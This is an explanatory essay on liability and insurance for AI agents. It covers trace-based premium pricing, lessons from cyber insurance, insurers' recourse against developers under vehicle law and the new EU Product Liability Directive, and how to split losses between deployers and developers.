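It is hard to decide when an insurer should be able to recover a payout from the deployer. If deployers had to repay the insurer whenever they were careless, the policy would protect them only against accidents that were nobody's fault. Limiting recovery to recklessness, such as switching off every approval step after a warning, would leave deployers with useful cover but give them less reason to avoid ordinary carelessness. Under either rule, the insurer and the deployer would still argue about how careful the deployer had been, but only after the victim had been paid.

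### Pricing from what agents do

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose basing premiums on an agent's traces, the logs of what it did with its tools. They score each action on five features, including how much it could damage and whether anyone could undo it. An action that only reads data scores zero. They then consider what the customer has at stake, because a command that is harmless in a test system may be disastrous at a bank. The insurer's expected payment for a task is:

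L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

In the formula, p is the chance of a loss, v is how clearly the evidence ties the loss to the agent, and ρ is the share the customer agrees to bear. S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible, C is the most the insurer will pay, and E is the average over possible losses. For the 200,000-euro deductible in the table, with clear evidence, ρ at zero and a high enough limit, the formula gives 800,000 ÷ 100,000, or 8 euros. The insurer adds a margin for its costs and for unusually bad losses.

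In tests on simulated customers, this method reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 per task to $569. When each product had a single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial companies received a subsidy of up to $55,000.

Insurers have no claims histories for agents yet, so Xu and colleagues calculated the losses with their own rules. This makes their results less impressive than they look, because it gave a large advantage to a pricing method built on the same rules. However, experts accepted 295 of the 300 calculations they checked. On 5,000 coding logs, the risk score correctly distinguished runs that went wrong from runs that did not about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

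Xu and colleagues point out that controls can prevent a loss that an accurate premium would only transfer. They also used the logs to decide when to ask for human review, move the agent to an isolated environment or stop it. The rule was to intervene whenever this would save more in expected claims than it cost. On 1,000 real coding logs, the rule reduced the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases by 72 per cent. This supports using such controls but does not show that deployers would adopt them in return for a lower premium.

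The method works only for agents with a defined job and limited permissions, because otherwise their logs are not comparable. It would work for the cooler agent but not for a general assistant that books flights one day and edits a database the next. After each model update, the insurer would also have to check whether the old logs still predicted the agent's behaviour.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes basing premiums on measurements, taken inside the model, of how rigid its preferences are, how independently it works and how persistently it pursues a goal. The proposal is untested. Insurers would also need information about the deployer, because the damage at PocketOS depended heavily on what the access token allowed.

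### The lesson of cyber insurance

Sceptics can point to cyber insurance, which was supposed to improve computer security. An insurer can pay less in claims by preventing break-ins, but also by narrowing its policies, hiring lawyers to resist claims, and having those lawyers commission the investigation of a break-in so that the findings stay confidential. Cyber insurers have often put more effort into these legal measures than into security. Many assessed customers' security by questionnaire, and an insurer that demanded expensive precautions risked losing business to one that did not.

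AI insurance could go the same way. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risks adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups and questions, but together they suggest that insurers are not looking very closely at how their customers manage AI risks.

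Under negligence, an insurer can save money by showing that its customer was careful. Strict liability would remove that defense, giving the insurer more reason to spend on prevention, though it could still dispute the size of the loss or whose agent caused it. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers ask for a detailed technical report before settling a major claim, which would make it easier to learn from an accident.

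Competition is a harder problem, because the insurer that asks the fewest questions may attract the most customers. Shenzhen required all its insurers to share records and apply the same surcharges. A law on agents could similarly require every insurer to give a discount for a few safeguards that are easy to check, such as separate backups and narrow credentials. The list of safeguards would need regular revision, but these two would limit the damage whichever model the agent used.

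## Sharing the loss between deployers and developers

Separate backups and narrow credentials limit the damage an agent can do, but only the developer can improve its model. If deployers and their insurers pay for every accident, the developer may have little financial reason to do so. Vehicle law deals with this through recourse, in which the operator's insurer pays the victim and then claims some or all of the money from the manufacturer.

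### How an insurer claims from the manufacturer

The law firm Taylor Wessing describes how a keeper's insurer can recover from a manufacturer in Germany. If a driverless shuttle injures a cyclist because its software is defective, she has one claim against the keeper under the Road Traffic Act and another against the manufacturer under product liability law. When the keeper's insurer pays her, her claim against the manufacturer should pass to the keeper and then to the insurer. Because the insurer is suing on her claim, it has to prove whatever she would have had to prove. When the German parliament allowed automated cars in 2017, it left the keeper's and manufacturer's insurers to work out who would bear the cost.

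Japan's 2018 panel also chose to rely on recourse. A robotaxi company's insurer can sue over a defective vehicle under Japanese product liability law, but that law does not cover pure software, so the florist's insurer would have to prove that the developer of her cooler's AI agent was negligent.

Britain has the simplest rule. Once the insurer and the victim have settled the amount, anyone else who was liable to the victim has the same liability to the insurer. The insurer must still show that the manufacturer was liable to the victim, and the 2018 Act doesn't make that easier. As of May 2026, no vehicles were on the official list, so nobody could yet have used this rule.

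In all three countries the insurer must pay victims even if no defect is proven, but it generally needs proof of a defect or negligence to recover the money. If nobody can explain an accident, the operator's side bears the loss.

### Why insurers rarely sue carmakers

Pütz, Murphy and colleagues (2018), in *Reasonable, Adequate and Efficient Allocation of Liability Costs for Automated Vehicles*, examined the German system after the 2017 reform. They found that it protected victims well but doubted that much of the cost would reach manufacturers. German motor insurers rarely brought recourse claims against anyone except their own customers, such as those who had broken the terms of their policies. The researchers give no count of claims against manufacturers, but they attribute the low number to human error, which causes over 90 per cent of accidents, so there is seldom a defect to sue over.

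That explanation will not hold once software does the driving, but Pütz and colleagues expect other obstacles to remain. The insurer has to prove a defect in complex software, and motor insurers employ few people who could find one, because ordinary car insurance does not require that expertise. Insurers may also lack the vehicle's data. An insurer that cannot estimate its chance of winning may prefer not to sue, particularly since it would have to pay lawyers again after settling with the victim. The keeper may lose a no-claims discount but cannot force the insurer to sue.

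Pütz and colleagues also suspect that motor insurers do not want to win too many claims against manufacturers. If manufacturers paid for most accidents, motorists would need less motor insurance, and the premiums would move to the companies that insure manufacturers. This is plausible for the industry as a whole but less convincing for a single insurer, which gains from a successful claim whatever its competitors do.

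Some German lawyers think the question matters little in practice, because motorists pay in the end, through either their premiums or the price of the car. Pütz and colleagues answer that if manufacturers pay, unreliable cars become more expensive and sell worse. But insurers can produce a similar effect without recourse by charging more to cover unreliable models, and German motor insurers already base premiums partly on each model's claims record. Insurers of AI agents could do the same, as long as an agent's claims record did not go out of date with every update.

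To make recourse easier, Pütz and colleagues propose that courts presume a defect whenever a vehicle crashes while driving itself. The manufacturer would then have to prove that the keeper or driver was at fault. In 2021 the Bundesrat suggested a similar presumption, for example in crashes that involve no other road user, and pointed out that insurers need easier proof as much as victims do. The Bundestag took note of the idea but left it out of that year's law on driverless vehicles.

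### What the new Product Liability Directive changes

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, removes several of these obstacles. It expressly allows someone who has taken over a victim's claim, such as an insurer, to sue.

| Obstacle to recourse | German law in 2018 | New Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence held by the manufacturer | Courts could order disclosure only under narrow conditions | Courts order disclosure if the claim is plausible, and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses |
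| Proof of a defect in complex software | Claimant had to prove it | Courts presume a defect if proof is excessively difficult and a defect is likely |
| Faults that arise after sale | Manufacturer could argue that the product was sound when sold | Manufacturer answers for its updates, and for missing safety updates, while it controls the product |
| Faults nobody could have discovered | No liability if undiscoverable at the time of sale | No liability if still undiscoverable while the manufacturer controls the product |
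| Small losses | No claim for property damage up to €500 | No threshold |
| Very large losses | €85 million cap on injuries from the same defect | No cap |

A manufacturer keeps control of its product for as long as it can supply updates, so the developer of a hosted agent cannot defend itself by arguing that a fault appeared only after the sale.

The recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) explain how its rules apply to AI. Software is a product even if customers only use it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system is its manufacturer. A claimant who asks for the presumption does not have to explain how the system works. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes, even if the manual lists every conceivable danger. If an agent contains another company's defective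 model, the victim can claim from both companies. If the developer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU.

Another recital may turn out to matter more for agents than for most products. It says that courts should be able to treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Since copies of the same version of an agent are identical, a single successful claim could help every other insurer with a claim about that version. (Each insurer would then have a reason to wait for somebody else to pay for the first case.)

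None of this makes the developer liable for every accident, because a claimant must still show that a defect is likely. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. It is uncertain whether the public is entitled to expect an agent that controls coolers to consider the wiring next door.

### The losses the Directive leaves out

Suppose the voltage dips from the florist's coolers also burn out a fridge in the flat above the bakery. Under strict liability for deployers, the florist must compensate both the tenant and the baker. The fridge is private property, so the tenant also has a claim against the developer if the agent was defective, and the florist's insurer can take over that claim. The baker has no such claim, because the Directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. The insurer could recover a few hundred euros for the fridge,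 but for the baker's freezer and spoiled stock it would have to prove the developer was negligent.

The rule for data is narrower still. If an agent destroys a laptop that a photographer uses for both work and family, the developer may have to replace the laptop but owes her nothing for files she used even partly for work. For private photos, the developer owes the cost of recovering them, unless she can restore them for free from a backup. Purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not by themselves grounds for a claim.

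Most of the harm that office agents do to businesses therefore falls outside the Directive. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove in some of these cases. A deployer's insurer currently has to rely on national negligence law or on the deployer's contract with the developer.

The Directive also bars individual countries from making liability for defective products stricter or more lenient than it provides, which probably rules out the broader presumption that Pütz and colleagues wanted. But countries may keep or introduce liability on other grounds, so a country could still make deployers strictly liable.

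### Germany is ready and Austria is late

The Bundestag scheduled its final vote on the German version for 8 October 2026 (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Nicolas reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) that the Bundestag passed the law, which applies from 9 December. Under the bill as introduced, companies liable for the same damage divide it mainly according to how far each caused it (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). German law divides the loss between the keepers of two colliding vehicles in much the same way.

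The German chambers of commerce objected in the DIHK's *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025) that the disclosure rules contradict fundamental principles of German civil procedure. The insurers' association, the GDV, agreed in its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* that disclosure on this scale is foreign to German law. It also called the stricter liability excessive and said there was no empirical evidence that victims had lacked protection.

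The insurers' association also speaks for the companies that insure manufacturers, which helps explain why it opposes rules that would make it easier for insurers to sue carmakers. It expects the rules to bring those companies more lawsuits and considerably higher costs. Its position somewhat supports the suspicion that the industry is not eager for recourse against manufacturers.

Austria will almost certainly miss the deadline. On 4 December, Januschewsky (2026) found in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the government had not put a bill before parliament. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so Austrian victims will mostly have to rely on the old law until parliament acts.

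The old law also still applies everywhere to products already on the market. This should matter only briefly for agents, because developers replace their models every few months and the recitals treat a substantially changed product as new, even when the change comes from a software update.

### Dividing every loss by a fixed share

When the deployer and the developer are both liable, somebody still has to decide how much each pays. In the earlier example, a million tasks without precautions lead to ten accidents costing 1 million euros each, and the deployer's safeguards prevent six of them for 3 euros per task. Suppose the developer can prevent three of the others by fixing a fault in the agent, at a cost of 1 euro per task, and nobody can prevent the last one.

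With both precautions, the task costs 5 euros: 3 for the safeguards, 1 for the fix and 1 for the remaining accident. The task is worth 6 euros to the company, so the company should now run it.

Suppose the law makes the developer pay a fixed share s of every loss and the deployer pay the rest. The fix saves the developer 3s euros per task, so the developer makes it if

3s ≥ 1, which means s ≥ 1/3

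The safeguards save the deployer 6(1 − s) euros, so the deployer buys them if

6(1 − s) ≥ 3, which means s ≤ 1/2

Any share of the loss between a third and a half leads both the deployer and the developer to act. The table assumes that the developer adds its costs to the fee for each task, so the deployer bears the total.

| Developer's share | Deployer buys safeguards? | Developer makes the fix? | Total cost per task | Does the company run a task worth €6? |
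|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No | €7 | No |
| 40 per cent | Yes | Yes | €5 | Yes |
| All | No | Yes | €8 | No |

A fixed share is easy to apply because nobody has to find out why an accident happened. The second scheme Japan's panel considered, in which manufacturers would have paid part of the compulsory insurance premium, could have worked this way.

A fixed share does not always work, however. If the fix costs 2 euros instead of 1, the developer makes it only if it bears at least two thirds of the loss, while the deployer still buys the safeguards only if the developer bears at most half. No fixed share meets both conditions, although the fix is still worth making because it prevents 3 euros of harm. In general, a fixed share can work only if the costs of the two precautions, each divided by the harm it prevents, add up to no more than one. With the 1-euro fix the total is 5/6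 (1/2 for the safeguards plus 1/3 for the fix), and with the 2-euro fix it is 7/6 (1/2 plus 2/3).

### Dividing the loss by its cause

The alternative is to make each side pay for the accidents it could have prevented. If neither takes precautions, the developer pays for the three accidents that the fix would have stopped, and the deployer pays for the other seven, including the one that nobody could have prevented. The developer saves 3 euros by spending 2, and the deployer saves 6 by spending 3, so both take precautions.

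This depends on somebody establishing the cause. Suppose courts attribute only some of the three accidents to the developer and leave the rest to the deployer. The 2-euro fix then pays for itself only if courts attribute at least two thirds of the accidents to the developer, and the 1-euro fix only if they attribute at least a third. Recourse can therefore influence developers even if many claims fail, but if insurers sue developers as rarely as they have sued carmakers, even the 1-euro fix will not pay for itself.

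Investigation also costs money. An insurer may spend 50,000 euros on experts to recover 1 million, but it won't do so to recover the price of a freezer. It could instead collect a hundred similar claims about the same version of an agent and have experts examine them together. Insurers and developers could also agree to split small losses in fixed shares and investigate only large ones. German liability insurers already have agreements with public health and accident insurers that split many losses by a set percentage without examining who was at fault.

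### What the contract says

A deployer and a developer can use a contract to change how the loss is divided between them. In theory, they should agree to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, however the law divides the loss, because a fix that costs 2 euros and prevents 3 euros of harm saves 1 euro that they can share. A large bank may be able to negotiate such an agreement, but a small business such as a florist accepts the developer's standard terms.

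Suppliers of online software commonly promise little in their standard terms about how well it will work. They often exclude indirect losses and limit their total liability to what the customer paid over the previous year. Many also require the customer to indemnify them, which means covering claims that others bring because of how the customer used the software. Under such a cap, a florist who pays 50 euros a month could recover at most 600 euros. If every customer had the same cap, the fix would save the developer about a fifth of a cent per task, so the developer would have no financial reason to make it. With an indemnity, if the tenant sued the developer over the fridge, the developer might try to recover the money from the florist.

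Suppliers accept more risk when important customers ask them to. In 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over their models' output. Large companies' lawyers were worried about copyright, but no comparable group of customers is worried about damage to bystanders' property.

There is a reasonable argument for capping developers' liability. A developer that charges 50 euros a month does not know what each customer will do with the agent, and unlimited liability would force it to raise prices for everybody, including those who use the agent for harmless work. But a cap low enough for developers to be comfortable with removes their incentive to fix the agent. In the example, the 1-euro fix pays for itself only if the cap is at least 333,000 euros per accident, and the 2-euro fix only if the cap is at least twice that.

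Under the Directive, a developer cannot use these contracts to limit its liability to the injured person. The German bill extends this protection to the person's legal successors, which seems to include an insurer that has taken over the injured person's claim. However, under the Civil Code the claim passes to a deployer such as the florist only to the extent that she is entitled to a contribution, so the developer could argue that she gave up most of that right when she accepted the cap. German courts also review standard terms between businesses and often refuse to enforce such limits, but a foreign supplier can usually choose another country's law. A statute on agents would do better to provide explicitly that a cap in standard terms does not apply to recourse.

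The Directive itself lets a manufacturer agree to waive its right of recourse against a small company whose software it builds into its product. This helps a start-up that sells software to a carmaker. With agents, a small company often builds its product on a large developer's model, so the exception rarely applies to the model's developer.

### Whether the developer should pay first

If recourse is this uncertain, there is a case for making the developer liable to the victim first. The developer can correct a fault in every copy of the agent at once and learn from accidents across all its customers, and it usually has more money than a small deployer such as a florist. Suing the developer directly would also avoid a second claim to pass the loss on. Pütz and colleagues make a similar point about cars, where paying the victim through one insurer and then recovering the money from another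 adds legal costs that consumers ultimately bear.

But deployers choose the task, the permissions and the supervision. If they pay for none of the harm, as in the last row of the table, the company drops its safeguards and the expected harm per task rises from 1 euro to 7. The florist's developer also knows nothing about her wiring and cannot control whether she reads the alerts.

Developers have some influence over how people use their agents. They can build an agent that refuses to work with an access token that permits deletion, or charge customers less if they require approval for irreversible actions. A developer that hosts the agent may also see more of a customer's habits than an insurer would. This influence extends to many of the precautions that would have mattered at PocketOS, but not to the wiring behind a shop.

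A developer that had paid the victim could also seek recourse against a careless deployer. The developer would have the logs, so it could often prove the carelessness, but a small business might be unable to pay. If the deployer's insurer pays the victim first and then seeks recourse against the developer, the developer can usually pay, but the insurer lacks the evidence. Legislators can more easily require developers to disclose evidence than give small businesses the money to pay. This favours starting with the deployer, as long as the deployer is insured. Where most deployers are uninsured, the victim's need for someone who can pay is a stronger reason to start with the developer.

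Some agents also have no developer to claim from. The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the florist had built her agent from such software, a rule that made only developers pay would leave the bakery with nothing, unless the law treated her as the developer.

A legislature could let victims choose whom to sue and leave the deployer and the developer to divide the loss afterwards. Most victims would probably choose the developer, because it has more money. The developer would then bear the loss whenever a careless deployer could not repay it, so it would have a good reason to supply its most powerful agents only to insured customers.
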